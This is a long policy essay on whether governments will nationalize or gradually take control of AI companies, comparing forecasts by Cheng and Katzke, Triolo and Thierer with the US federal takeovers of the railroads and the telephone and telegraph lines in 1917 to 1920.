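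But some executives take the possibility seriously. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reported in March 2026 that Sam Altman had said it might be better if building AGI were a government project. The chief executive of Palantir, a data analysis company that works for the military, warned that the industry was inviting nationalization if it planned to take everyone's white-collar jobs while refusing to help the armed forces. Such a takeover might not require a terrifying demonstration, because companies that angered both workers and the Pentagon could give a government a motive and the public consent it usually lacks without a crisis.

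## The view that government control will grow in steps without a takeover

Other writers expect governments to get most of what they want from AI companies without taking them over. Officials would add one measure at a time, perhaps a reporting duty one year and a limit on foreign customers the next, while the companies kept their owners and managers. Control could become very extensive this way, with no single point at which the state took charge.

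### Why Cheng and Katzke doubt there will be a single project

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke published *Soft Nationalization* in August 2024, two months after Aschenbrenner predicted a government project to build AGI. They accept much of his reasoning about motives. They expect the US government to want more control because American companies lead in AI, advanced AI will matter a great deal to national security, and the government has for decades treated military and technological superiority as a top priority. They disagree with him about the form that control will take, and they stress that they are predicting what the government will do, not recommending it.

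One argument for this view is that officials would worry about losing the American lead in AI, because merging the laboratories would remove competition between them and leave fewer approaches to try. American policymakers have also mostly believed since the 1980s that private firms innovate better than the state, and nationalizing AI would require a major change in that belief.

Cheng and Katzke also think a takeover would be extremely hard to carry out. When they were writing, Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had tied their AI laboratories closely to the rest of their businesses. Nvidia, which had about 80 percent of the market for AI chips, was worth $3 trillion. Shareholders of such companies would fight a takeover in court and in Congress.

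Finally, they think a takeover would be unnecessary. The government mainly cares about a few things, such as cyberattacks, weapons and China's access to the technology. It can control those while leaving most of a company's business alone. Owning the company would add legal and political trouble and give it little extra control.

This last argument seems the strongest. The companies' size is mainly an obstacle to owning them, not to controlling them. The difficulty of separating a laboratory from its parent company applies much more to Google than to OpenAI or Anthropic, which are not divisions of larger companies. Officials might lose faith in markets if they seriously feared that a private company was about to cause a catastrophe, and they would then treat the legal obstacles as problems for lawyers to solve. But even very frightened officials would have to decide what they would gain from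 running the whole company.

### Thirteen sets of levers

Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of "policy levers." Each set ranges from fairly ordinary regulation to much more intrusive measures.

| What the government controls | Light version | Heavy version |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring of usage and incidents | Permanent officials inside the laboratories |
| Management | Government advisers | Government approval or appointment of executives |
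| Research projects | One-off contracts | Merger of key teams into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Ban on runs above a certain size |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A government agency as sole distributor |
| Uses | Reports on use and misuse | An agency that decides every permitted use |
| Computing power | Reports on chips and data centers | Public ownership of the largest data centers |
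| Staff | Security clearances | Government employment, in the extreme by conscription |
| Research findings | Classification of some work | Government ownership of the intellectual property |
| Cybersecurity | Reports of security incidents | Mandatory audits by government agencies |
| Containment | Isolated testing | A switch that lets an agency shut a system down |
| Shares | A minority stake | A full buyout |
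| Profits | Limits on moving profits abroad | Caps on investors' returns |

They expect officials to use several measures together, because one often makes another work. In one of their illustrative scenarios, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of top American AI researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. The US government responds by restricting where key researchers may travel and work, and places officials inside the laboratories to identify them. It also funds joint research projects that give the researchers some of the money they had been leaving for. None of these measures would have much effect alone, and none requires the government to own a laboratory.

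One form of government influence can turn into another without a crisis, as when a subsidy to Intel became part ownership. Klaassen notes that much of the $8.9 billion for the government's shares came from unpaid grants that the company was already due.

The precedents that Cheng and Katzke cite give their view less support. They mostly cite peacetime practice for the lighter levers, such as the inspectors stationed at nuclear power plants. But they cite the War Industries Board of the First World War for joint public and private management, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 for government-appointed directors and executives, and General Motors in 2009 for majority ownership. The list is short and the pattern has exceptions, but it suggests that governments can use the lighter levers at any time and usually need an emergency to use the heavier ones.

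Some of the heavy levers, such as appointing a company's executives, would themselves be takeovers. The view that control will grow gradually therefore leaves open how far it will go. At the light end of the list, a duty to report security incidents is ordinary regulation that applies in many industries, and calling it any sort of nationalization seems an exaggeration.

The list is so broad that almost anything a government does to an AI company will count as a step. The view is testable only if it predicts that the steps will stop short of running the company. Cheng and Katzke roughly predict this. They think the government can meet its security needs in nearly all scenarios by combining levers, and that it would use total nationalization only as a last resort. They expect its involvement to build up over about two to five years, and the success or failure of the early measures to help determine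 whether it resorts to total nationalization.

One of their own scenarios ends in full nationalization. In 2035 a biotechnology startup discovers that its AI method for designing vaccines also makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses. Nobody has released a virus, but the government is alarmed enough to buy the whole company, take its staff into a federal agency and ban similar private research. The scenario is only an illustration, and a startup is far easier to buy than Google, but it shows that even writers who doubt there will be a Manhattan Project for AI can imagine a discovery too dangerous to leave in private hands.

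### Triolo's three stages

Paul Triolo, a Washington analyst of technology policy and China, described a more definite sequence in The Cairo Review in the summer of 2026. He thinks the word "nationalization" hides the practical questions of who holds a model, who may release it and who has the final say over its use. Governments can settle all of these without seizing a company.

He expects the United States to begin by having companies report on their models, data centers and security incidents, and let the government test what they build. Triolo thought this was already happening to some degree through voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office.

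The next step would be conditional permission, in which the government would have a say over some releases, especially of models with dangerous hacking or biology capabilities. It might restrict those models to trusted users and limit the release of model weights, the trained numbers someone needs to run a model independently.

The last of Triolo's stages is operational integration, in which companies develop some models in secret for the government and come to depend on military and intelligence contracts. The government would also direct some of their computing capacity. This is close to a takeover of part of the business, although Triolo expects the companies to remain privately owned. He compares this arrangement to the defense industry, which Aschenbrenner also thought his project might resemble. They may disagree less about the outcome than about whether the country will reach it through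 one big national project or many smaller decisions.

Triolo expects the indirect route because the companies have become entangled with so much else, including cloud computing contracts, energy deals and consumer products. A direct takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability and the Constitution that would be hard to settle quickly.

The government has moved some way toward conditional permission since he wrote. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In early August it reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the most capable models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes the framework as voluntary in name only. The framework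 was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that even the list of models it covered was unclear.

These moves fit the order of Triolo's stages, but they look more reactive than planned. In June, researchers and industry critics told reporters that the country was regulating frontier models through emergency intervention without a clear process, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Triolo suggests that soft nationalization may advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. If so, gradual growth in government control also needs triggers, though each is much smaller than a war and increases control by less.

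Triolo also sees a drawback that might slow the growth of government control. Each time the US government gains more power over model releases, customers have another reason to prefer open models, particularly Chinese ones, that it cannot switch off.

### What would push the government further

Triolo names four triggers that could move the United States to operational integration or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold of danger, for instance by finding unknown software flaws or making biological engineering much easier. The effect would be stronger if the company itself said that general release was unsafe. Triolo regards Mythos as an early example.
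- The government loses visibility, because it learns of a major training run or a jump in ability too late, or cannot test the model independently.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models for tasks such as cyber operations and logistics, and demand guaranteed access and the right to override the company.
- A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that a rival has combined frontier models with its military in a threatening way.

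None of these requires a war or any large-scale damage. Most are alarming events, but military dependence is a slow change with no obvious date, much like the pressures that Mulder says led to the nationalizations of the 2020s.

The earlier stages could also make some triggers for a takeover less likely and others more likely. Good reporting could remove one reason for a takeover by making it less likely that a training run will surprise officials. Closer integration makes the military more dependent on the companies, which could add another reason. It would also make a takeover easier to carry out in a later emergency, because the government would already have cleared staff, secure buildings and officials who knew the companies well.

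Triolo calls outright nationalization a "crisis option" that becomes serious only if the earlier stages fail to satisfy the government or a crisis occurs. His position on timing is therefore fairly close to the view that governments wait for a war or emergency. The main difference is that he expects government control to grow substantially beforehand. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which Triolo reads as early contingency planning rather than an imminent policy.

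Triolo makes a similar argument about China. He says Beijing has less need to nationalize its AI companies because it can already steer them through party channels, security reviews, model registration and the allocation of computing power. Many people in Washington assume it could nationalize them overnight, but seizing a leading laboratory might drive away the researchers who made it valuable. His account is quite different from the early Chinese nationalization in *AI 2027*, and it implies that even a government facing few legal obstacles may prefer to take control gradually.

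### Thierer's objection to any government control

Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute in June 2026, thinks a gradual growth in government control should worry people nearly as much as a takeover. He argues that people learn which products and companies work because markets allow many to be tried and to fail. Under government control, officials would choose the winners, and companies would focus on pleasing them.

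Thierer's best historical evidence concerns Alfred Kahn, an economist who wrote in 1971 that regulators responsible for an industry's performance come to equate the public interest with the interests of existing companies. President Carter later chose Kahn to help fix the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the airlines had so much influence over the board that only abolishing it would help passengers, and he worked with others in the administration and Congress to do so. The board's history supports Thierer's warning about political favoritism, but it also shows that a government can give up long-established control in peacetime.

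Thierer adds that government control would weaken the United States against its rivals and threaten free speech. The administration has already used a special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. If officials had similar influence over an AI company, they could press it to change what its models tell people about politics. They would not need full ownership to do this, so the danger counts against soft nationalization as well as hard. Thierer would address AI's problems through broad-based taxes or regulations that apply generally.

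Cheng and Katzke would probably answer that they are forecasting government control, and that a harmful policy can still happen. Thierer's case might support part of their forecast, since they expect officials who share his faith in competition to avoid a full takeover. They could also say that general rules would not meet some security needs. A tax on all companies would not keep a dangerous model away from a foreign intelligence service, and a president who had just heard about such a model would want to act on that model specifically. Thierer could fairly reply that officials justify each new power this way, and that Cheng and Katzke give little reason to expect officials to stop. His own alternative also partly fits the gradual view, because a general duty to report safety tests would be the first step in the growth of government control.

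### Where the three views part

The three views differ on several questions that history may help answer. Did war cause the earlier takeovers by creating problems that private firms could not solve, or did it only permit what officials already wanted to do? If war caused them, AI companies are fairly safe from takeover in peacetime, but if it only permitted them, some other event might too. Do states give up control afterwards, as a forecast of temporary control assumes, or does each measure stay in place and the next build on it? Is an emergency short of war, such as a banking collapse or an epidemic, enough, and does it lead governments to run companies or only to rescue them? Can states act on a warning of great danger before anyone has been hurt? And does AI resemble the old cases closely enough for these lessons to apply, given that a government can put a manager in charge of a railroad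 and expect the trains to keep running, while an AI company's best researchers can resign?

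## US railroads under federal control, 1917 to 1920

The federal government ran the railroads from the end of December 1917 to March 1, 1920. They are a good first test of whether war causes takeovers or only permits them, because they were in trouble before the United States entered the First World War. One explanation for the takeover is that the war made demands that private companies could not meet. Another is that the industry was already failing, so the government would have had to step in eventually and the war only determined when.

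### A weak industry with good earnings

The Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency founded in 1887, regulated what the railroads could charge. It had little power until 1906, when Congress let it set maximum rates. From 1910 it could also suspend a proposed increase for up to ten months while the railroad tried to prove that the new rate was reasonable. *Railroads and Government* (Dixon, 1922) describes the companies' requests for higher rates under this system. In 1910 they asked for increases across the East and West but failed to persuade the commission. In July 1914 the commission turned down most of another request, but in October it allowed 5 percent because the war in Europe had disrupted business. In the spring of 1917 the companies asked for 15 percent. The commission found no nationwide emergency and allowed increases only in some eastern rates.

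Costs were rising while average receipts for carrying a ton one mile fell by about 5 percent between 1908 and 1916. *When the Government Took Over the Railroads*, an article in the magazine Financial History (Martorelli 2024), reports that the industry's income also dropped 11 percent in the recession that came with the European war. By late 1915 about a sixth of the country's track belonged to bankrupt companies. Critics blamed the commission for being stingy. Dixon, an economist at Princeton, thinks this is too simple, because investors were nervous about any industry whose prices a public body controlled, and mismanagement at several railroads had made them more nervous. The companies found it hard to raise money and stopped building tracks and terminals ahead of demand.

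The railroads entered the war short of capacity, but "failing" seems too strong a word for their finances. Their operating income was 4.1 percent of their investment in the year to June 1914, 5.9 percent two years later, and 6.2 percent in calendar 1916, the highest figure in a series that starts in 1908.

The congestion also began before the United States was at war. EBSCO's *The Use of US Railroads During Wartime* describes how cargo bound for the East Coast piled up in 1916, leaving the South and West short of cars because the loaded ones were stuck near the ports. In January 1917, three months before the American declaration of war, the commission called the confusion unprecedented. But much of that cargo was going to the armies in Europe, so this was already a wartime problem.

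### Eight months of voluntary coordination

From the first day of the war, the government had the legal power to take over the railroads. A clause in the army appropriations act of August 29, 1916 let the president take possession of any transportation system "in time of war". He could not have used this power in peacetime, however badly the railroads performed.

President Wilson waited more than eight months after the declaration of war to use his power to take over the railroads. On April 11, 1917, five days after the declaration, railroad executives promised to set aside competition and run their lines for the national good. Their five-member committee, the Railroads' War Board, cut passenger trains, sent empty boxcars wherever shippers needed them, and persuaded customers to load each car to 10 percent above its marked capacity. By December the railroads had carried nearly 1.9 million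 troops. Hirrel (2024), in *America Mobilizes*, calls railroad operations the most spectacular failure of the home front, but thinks the railroads moved troops creditably.

The railroads' problem was moving freight. By July, the number of cars stuck at East Coast ports had fallen to 60,000, and shippers elsewhere were short only 33,000 empty cars. By early November, Financial History reports, more than 180,000 loaded cars were waiting at the ports and the shortage of empty cars had grown to 148,000.

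Competition between the companies limited what the board could do. Each dealt with its own customers, and a railroad that sent freight over a rival's emptier line lost the revenue, which the law forbade them to share. The board asked the attorney general to promise not to prosecute, but he refused, according to Railway Age's *The Great Railroad War*, a review of a history of the period. The board did not order the eastern railroads to pool all their equipment and run as one system until November 24.

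The government also made the congestion worse. Its officials tagged so many shipments as priority that at times more than 80 percent of rail freight had a tag. Trains full of war goods reached the ports before anyone was ready to unload them. Rockoff (2004), in *Until it's Over, Over There*, notes that even William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary whom Wilson later put in charge of the railroads, admitted the early priority system had backfired. The army and navy took over coastal ships, whose cargo then had to go by rail. The draft took some 70,000 railroad workers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Railroad War Board*, and an exceptionally cold winter followed.

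In early December the Interstate Commerce Commission told Congress that voluntary measures could never be enough. It proposed that either Congress suspend most of the antitrust laws and help the companies operate as a single organization, or the government take possession of the railroads.

### Why Wilson chose a takeover

President Wilson took control of the railroads through the secretary of war in a proclamation of December 26, 1917, effective at noon on December 28 (Wilson 1917). In an accompanying statement, *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* (1917), he called the step "imperatively necessary" because the country had to organize its transport under a single authority.

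Wilson took over the western railroads too, although there was no congestion west of Chicago, so congestion cannot have been the only reason for the takeover. Dixon thinks the companies might have handled the traffic fairly well if the government had helped them cooperate, and he puts more weight on money and labor. The railroads needed to borrow for new locomotives and cars just as the Treasury was asking investors to put all their savings into war loans. The railroads also had no priority for steel, and munitions plants were hiring away their workers. On December 1, two of the four train crew unions, known as the brotherhoods, demanded raises of about 40 percent. The companies could hardly pay that without higher rates, and rate cases took months.

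The war had created or worsened each of these problems, and a company could not solve them by running its trains better. Little evidence suggests that Wilson had been waiting for an excuse to take over. He praised the executives and said he was not acting "because of any dereliction or failure on their part", in words reprinted in *In Our First Year of the War*. He needed the same men to keep the trains moving, so his eight months of restraint are stronger evidence than his praise. The railroad managers offered little resistance. By the end of 1917, Railway Age's reviewer writes, they and the War Board were appealing to the government to run the railroads as one large system.

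### The terms of the Federal Control Act

Wilson took control of the railroads before settling how much to pay their owners. The newspaper report *President Outlines Views in Address* recounts that he asked Congress in January 1918 for $500 million and a guarantee of the companies' income. Congress granted both in the Federal Control Act of March 21 (U.S. Congress, 1918).

The government offered each company a yearly rent of up to its average operating income for the three years ending in June 1917. The government kept any railroad earnings above the rent, and the Treasury covered any shortfall. The government had to return the property in substantially as good repair as it had found it. Companies could not raise their dividends without the president's approval. A company that rejected the offer still lost control of its railroad, but it could take its claim to a board of referees and then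 to court.

The rents came to about $945 million a year. Many people thought this was too generous, while some companies, such as the Southern Railway, complained that recent investments had not yet shown up in their earnings. Dixon considers the rents fair, because the three years on which they were based included one very poor year and the best on record. Britain had promised its railway companies the income of their last full year before the government took control, and he calculates that this formula would have given the American companies almost exactly the same amount.

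Renting was also far cheaper in the short run than buying. The railroads were worth around $16 billion, while by Rockoff's figures the federal government was spending only about $1 billion a year just before the country entered the war.

The Federal Control Act of 1918 allowed federal control to last for the war and up to 21 months after the formal exchange of peace treaties. Its last section described the act as emergency legislation that implied nothing about future policy on railroad ownership. The time limit turned out not to matter, because the Senate refused to ratify the Treaty of Versailles and the 21 months had not begun when the government returned the railroads.

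### What federal operation achieved

McAdoo became director general of a new agency, the United States Railroad Administration. He divided the country into regions and put an experienced railroad executive in charge of each. The executives had to give up their company posts, but the organizations below them stayed largely intact, so the government directed the industry through people who already knew how to run it.

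The agency had authority that the War Board had lacked. It ignored shippers' preferred routes when another was faster, and sent more export freight to southern ports. It often refused to let a shipment start until someone had confirmed that it could be unloaded on arrival. On one stretch in Pennsylvania, the Baltimore and Ohio began using two other companies' tracks, which let it move more than five times as much freight as its own line could carry. Financial History reports that the shortage of 148,000 cars had become a mild surplus by November 1918.

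The congestion continued into January 1918, the first full month of federal control. Industrial production fell sharply as coal deliveries almost stopped and factories and schools closed for lack of fuel. Rockoff finds that output recovered once the railroads were moving again. The averages for the year show a fairly modest improvement. By Dixon's figures, each freight car carried 29.1 tons in 1918, up from 27.0 in 1917, but traveled 24.9 miles a day, down from 26.1. The product of the two rose only about 3 percent. The agency probably helped most by getting cars to the right places, which a national average does not measure.

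### Wages, rates and the deficit

A commission that McAdoo appointed recommended raises for everyone earning less than $250 a month, with the largest percentage increases for the lowest paid. More awards followed, and by early 1920 they had added an estimated $965 million a year to the wage bill, slightly more than the government was paying in rent. McAdoo also extended the eight-hour day to all railroad workers and banned discrimination against union members, and the agency later signed national agreements on working conditions. The raises were no larger than those in many other industries, and Dixon thinks most of them were unavoidable.

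The government raised rates much more easily than the companies had. The Federal Control Act let the president put new rates into effect by filing them with the Interstate Commerce Commission, which could hear complaints but could not suspend the rates. On May 25, 1918, the Railroad Administration announced a 25 percent increase in freight rates, after the companies had spent the previous year trying and failing to get 15 percent. Shippers were paying the new rates a month later.

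Even this was not enough. The first raises ran from January 1918 but the higher rates only from June, which left 1918 with a shortfall of more than $200 million. Costs kept rising in 1919 and the agency did not order another general increase. Estimates of the total loss grew as the bills arrived:

| Estimate | Loss to the government | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Walker Hines, McAdoo's successor, 1920 | $0.9 billion | Federal control and the agency's expenses through 1920 |
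| James Davis, who settled the agency's accounts, 1921 | Over $1.2 billion | The same, with further claims by companies and others |
| Dixon, 1922 | At least $1.85 billion | Federal control plus a six-month income guarantee after it |

These losses are weak evidence that the government ran the railroads badly. Rockoff, following a study by the economist John Maurice Clark, treats $1.2 billion of them as a transfer from taxpayers to shippers, because shippers paid less than the cost of the service. Dixon doubts that private managers would have done much better in 1919, when they would have faced the same wage demands and needed the commission's approval for every rate increase.

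The deficit also fits rather badly with Higgs's theory that governments take control in a crisis partly to hide what their policies cost. The government openly paid the railroads' owners a good rate, and officials had to keep asking Congress for money to cover the losses. The government may have hidden part of the cost from shippers, but that part appeared in the public federal budget.

### Why the government gave the railroads back

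When the fighting ended in November 1918, many people expected the government to give up control of the railroads quickly. McAdoo, who was about to leave office, surprised them by proposing to keep control until January 1924. Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* explains that he thought the railroads needed huge investments that private owners were unlikely to make. He also wanted to see how a unified system performed in normal conditions, since war was a poor test.

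Dixon sees some merit in the plan but thinks it would have led to permanent government ownership. The companies would have collected their rent however badly the trains ran, and their debts to the government would have grown until they could not repay them. The public was tired of wartime restrictions, and the plan got almost no popular support.

The railroad unions went further, backing a proposal by their lawyer, Glenn Plumb, for the government to buy the railroads and lease them to a corporation with fifteen directors. The president would appoint five, the operating officials would choose five, and the other employees would choose the other five. The government and the employees would split any surplus, and rates would come down when the government's share grew large enough. This would have been nationalization, though Plumb did not want the government to run the trains and thought it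 would fail if it tried. The Plumb Plan had almost no influence on Congress.

In December 1918 Wilson told Congress that he had no solution for the railroads but was convinced it would be wrong to go back to the old system unchanged. In May 1919 he announced that the owners would get their railroads back at the end of the year, and he later changed the date to March 1, 1920. The uncertainty damaged the Railroad Administration's last year. Its best executives went back to their companies, shippers regained the right to choose their routes, and nobody could plan far ahead.

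### What stayed behind

U.S. Congress' *An Act To provide for the termination of Federal control of railroads* (1920), better known as the Transportation Act of 1920, returned the railroads to their owners but greatly enlarged the Interstate Commerce Commission's powers. The commission could now set minimum as well as maximum rates. Railroads needed its approval to issue securities or to merge, and it could direct the use of their cars in an emergency. A new Railroad Labor Board would hear disputes over pay. For the first two years, the commission had to set rates that would let the railroads in each region, taken together, earn at least 5.5 percent on the value of their property, a rule the companies had wanted for years. A company that earned more than 6 percent had to hand half of the excess to a public fund.

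The act also specifically preserved the president's authority under the 1916 law to take over transportation in a future war. The office of director general lasted for years because there were still accounts to settle. Coolidge (1925), in *Proclamation, December 14, 1925*, appointed a new director general almost six years after the railroads had gone back to their owners.

The government gave up operating the railroads but kept more authority over them than it had held in 1916, which looks like a clear ratchet effect. Rockoff, however, describes the war's institutional legacies as limited and cites the return of the railroads as an example. The two views differ partly because of what he counts. The Railroad Administration stopped running trains and federal spending on it ended, but the commission's new authority cost the budget little.

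The war's part in creating that authority is harder to judge. Reformers had proposed many of the changes long before, and a joint committee of Congress had been studying railroad regulation, including government ownership, since 1916. Some of the act would probably have passed anyway. Dixon thinks Congress adopted measures it had previously ignored because the upheaval of the war made large reforms seem easy and federal operation had shown that some of them worked.

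### Was failure the cause and war the deadline?

The timing gives some support to the claim that war alone was not enough to cause the takeover. The United States had been at war since April 1917, but Wilson took over the railroads only when voluntary coordination had broken down. The Second World War also supports the claim, because it was a much larger war for the United States, yet the government did not run the railroads for a similarly long period.

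The railroads' financial problems alone did not lead to the federal takeover. Their returns were lowest in 1914 and 1915, when many of the companies were bankrupt, yet the government did not take them over then. It had ordinary remedies for an industry that could not pay for new track, such as higher rates and easier mergers, and it adopted both by law in 1920. Without a war, the investigation that Congress began in 1916 would more likely have led to a similar law than to federal operation.

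The war filled the eastern ports, drew workers and capital away from the railroads, and activated the only law under which Wilson could take them over, so it did more than set a deadline. The breakdown in rail service explains why he acted in December and not in April, when the US entered the war. If AI companies resemble the railroads in this respect, a government at war might leave them alone as long as they could supply what it needed.

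The government was also partly responsible for the breakdown. Its regulators had held down rates, its lawyers would not let the companies pool their revenue, and its officials had clogged the lines with priority freight. The War Board's order to run the eastern railroads as one system had been in force for barely a month when Wilson took over. Congress never tried the commission's other remedy, which was to suspend the antitrust laws. Dixon concludes that private operation would have been impossible during the war, mainly because of money and labor. He may be right, but the companies never had the chance to try running the railroads with the government's help.

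## US telephone and telegraph lines under the Post Office, 1918 to 1919

The Post Office ran the country's telephone and telegraph lines for one year, starting at midnight on July 31, 1918. President Wilson had taken over the railroads after freight service broke down, but the telephones were working when he took them over. Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, was the main force behind this takeover and had been trying to bring the wires into public ownership since 1913. Officials using a war to carry out an existing plan are much better illustrated by this case than by the railroads.

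### Burleson's campaign

The plan predated both Burleson and the telephone. *The Wires Go to War*, a legal history of the takeover (Janson and Yoo, 2013), traces it back to 1845, when an earlier postmaster general asked Congress for a public telegraph. President Grant supported the idea in 1871. Congressional committees endorsed versions of it sixteen times, but Congress never passed one. By 1913, after Britain had bought its telephone system, the United States was the only major country whose telephones were privately owned.

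Burleson joined Wilson's cabinet in 1913. In his first annual report, that December, he argued that the telegraph was by nature a monopoly, that only the government would run it unselfishly, and that the same reasoning applied to the telephone. Representative David Lewis of Maryland defended the idea in 35 pages of the Congressional Record. In January 1914 Burleson sent the Senate a report of nearly 150 pages in favor of public ownership. Congress rejected the idea, as Kittross notes in *Documents in American Telecommunications Policy* (1977).

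Wilson himself was not convinced by the case for public ownership and had written that regulation was usually better. In December 1913 his administration found another way to deal with AT&T, the largest telephone company. AT&T and its local companies, together known as the Bell System, had been buying up their competitors, the independents. To settle an antitrust dispute, AT&T promised to stop buying competitors, sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, and let independents connect to its long-distance lines. The promise became known as the Kingsbury Commitment, after the AT&T vice president who negotiated it. Janson and Yoo think it drew Wilson's attention away from public ownership.

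Burleson repeated his proposal in his annual reports. He also sought smaller takeovers, such as of the telephones in Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. In January and February 1917, before the United States entered the war, a House committee held hearings on taking over the telephones of Washington, D.C.

In January 1918, Representative James Aswell of Louisiana introduced a bill for permanent government operation of the whole telephone system. It died in committee, even though the country had been at war for nine months and the government had just taken over the railroads. This suggests that war alone was not enough to make Congress approve public ownership.

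### How a permanent plan became a wartime measure

In the spring of 1918, telegraph operators threatened to strike unless Western Union accepted their union. They postponed a strike planned for April and called another for July 8. At the end of June, Aswell tried again with a resolution that would let the president take over the telegraph and telephone systems, but only for the duration of the war.

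The House committee heard three witnesses, Burleson and the secretaries of war and the navy, all of whom already favored permanent public ownership. They warned that government secrets could reach the enemy over private wires and that a strike would cripple the war effort. Neither argument was very strong for telephones. In May 1916 the Navy had sent all communications between its bases and ships over AT&T's network for three days, and the test went well under private ownership. The union threatening to strike represented telegraph workers. Western Union's president, Newcomb Carlton, told a Senate committee that he saw no need to take over the telegraph and even less need to take over the telephone, though he had also said publicly that he would rather have the government than a union. AT&T did not testify. Its vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, later claimed that both committees had turned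 him away.

The resolution's supporters did not claim there was an emergency. Thetus Sims, who managed it on the House floor, said only that the power "might be needed at any moment". Burleson wanted it passed so that the president could act "if necessary". Wilson promised to use the power only if the telegraph workers went on strike.

House members knew that Burleson favored government ownership. Martin Madden, a Republican from Illinois, called him "a 'bug' on Government ownership". Madden conceded that nobody in the House would refuse Wilson a power he said he needed to win the war, but pointed out that Wilson had not said he needed this one. Supporters promptly produced a letter in which Wilson said he did, and the House passed the resolution by 222 votes to 4.

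Wilson signed the resolution on July 16 and used it on July 22. By then the union had called off the July strike at the secretary of labor's request. In his proclamation, Wilson wrote only that control was "deemed necessary for the national security and defense". It is unclear why he abandoned his assurance within a week. He may have expected the union to call a third strike, or Burleson may have persuaded him.

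The war gave the government the legal authority and public consent to take over the lines, though private operation had not failed. Congress authorized the takeover because private operation might fail, and the president acted without waiting for a failure.

### Managers who stayed where they were

The Post Office did not know how to run a telephone network. In its resolution, Congress required "just compensation" but included none of the detailed terms it had written for the railroads. Burleson summoned AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, to Washington, and many people expected him to fire Vail. Vail felt helpless and told Burleson to set whatever payment he liked: "You fix it, and I'll be satisfied." Burleson had expected a selfish autocrat, but he soon called Vail a true friend and relied on his advice in all telephone matters.

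On August 1 Burleson ordered every officer and employee to keep doing the same work under the same bosses. A board of three Post Office officials and David Lewis supervised them at first, but in December Burleson handed operations to a new board composed entirely of industry executives. *The Business of America*, a column in American Heritage, concludes that the Post Office in effect hired AT&T to run its own business.

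The takeover also paid AT&T well. Under a contract that Burleson approved in October, the government would maintain the property, pay the taxes, keep up AT&T's dividend of $8 a share and cover any losses. AT&T's local companies would keep paying the parent company a fee of 4.5 percent. Janson and Yoo describe this as the government guaranteeing AT&T's previous rate of return and taking all the risk.

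Federal control was still a takeover, because the Post Office could remove managers who refused to cooperate. Clarence Mackay was president of the Commercial Cable Company, which ran undersea telegraph cables in competition with Western Union. President Wilson added the cables to the takeover on November 2, 1918, and Postmaster General Albert Burleson's order assuming control of them came on November 18, a week after the armistice. Burleson wanted the two companies' cables operated together. When Mackay refused, Burleson put Western Union's president in charge of them, and in March 1919 he barred Commercial Cable's officers, directors and owners from supervising the business. Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, kept his position because he cooperated. He could do so without giving up his own aims, since he and Burleson both wanted a single national telephone system.

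### Higher rates and more strikes

Vail had worried that he could not raise capital under government control. Carlton told him, "It's your salvation," because the government could raise AT&T's rates. Carlton was right. On August 28 Burleson let telephone companies charge new customers $5 to $15 for installation, something AT&T had wanted for years. Such a charge legally fell within each state's jurisdiction, as Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010) explains, so without Burleson's nationwide order AT&T would have needed the approval of state regulators.

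Postmaster General Albert Burleson justified the fee for new telephone connections as a war measure to discourage installations while labor and materials were scarce. A week after the armistice, he acknowledged that this reason no longer applied. He cut the fee to $3.50 but kept it, now arguing that new customers should pay what it cost to connect them.

The larger increases also came after the fighting had stopped. Long-distance rates went up about 20 percent in January 1919, with big discounts for calls at night, and Burleson approved higher local rates in March. Together the increases were worth roughly $50 million. They were modest for the time, since consumer prices rose 17 percent a year from mid-1917 to mid-1919, by Purple Motes' figures. But supporters of public ownership had argued that a telephone system without shareholders to satisfy would be cheaper. Aswell, who had sponsored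 the takeover, said he owed Congress an apology if government control meant higher rates.

Government control did not prevent strikes either. Burleson thought government employees should have no loyalty to any outside organization, apparently including unions. In April 1919 a telephone strike spread across much of New England. Burleson told Wilson that giving in would be a fatal mistake, and estimated that meeting the Boston operators' demands nationwide would cost the Bell companies nearly $40 million and the independents nearly $12 million. That was about as much as all his rate increases were worth. The takeover was supposed to guard against a telegraph strike, but the telegraph operators also went on strike on June 11.

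### Dakota Central

State regulators were the angriest about the rate increases, because setting local telephone rates had been their job. Courts in ten states blocked $16 million of the increases. South Dakota's case reached the Supreme Court, which decided it on June 2, 1919.

The state had a good argument about timing. Burleson ordered the long-distance increase in December 1918, after the president had told Congress that the war was over, so it was hard to see how higher rates could help win it. The state's side also argued that conditions in July 1918 had not justified a takeover, and questioned the motives behind it.

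In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dakota Cent. Tel. Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), Chief Justice White refused to consider whether conditions justified the takeover or what motivated it. He held that Congress could authorize the takeover under its power to wage war. Congress had let the president act "whenever he shall deem it necessary", and an alleged abuse of that discretion was "beyond the reach of judicial power". Because the government now operated the lines and owned the revenue, it could also set local rates. Only Justice Brandeis dissented, without giving reasons.

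This is probably the most important part of the episode for judging whether a takeover needs a real emergency. Under a law worded like this one, the president decides whether the emergency exists. The only real check came when Congress chose the wording, and it did so relying on an assurance that Wilson later ignored.

### What it cost

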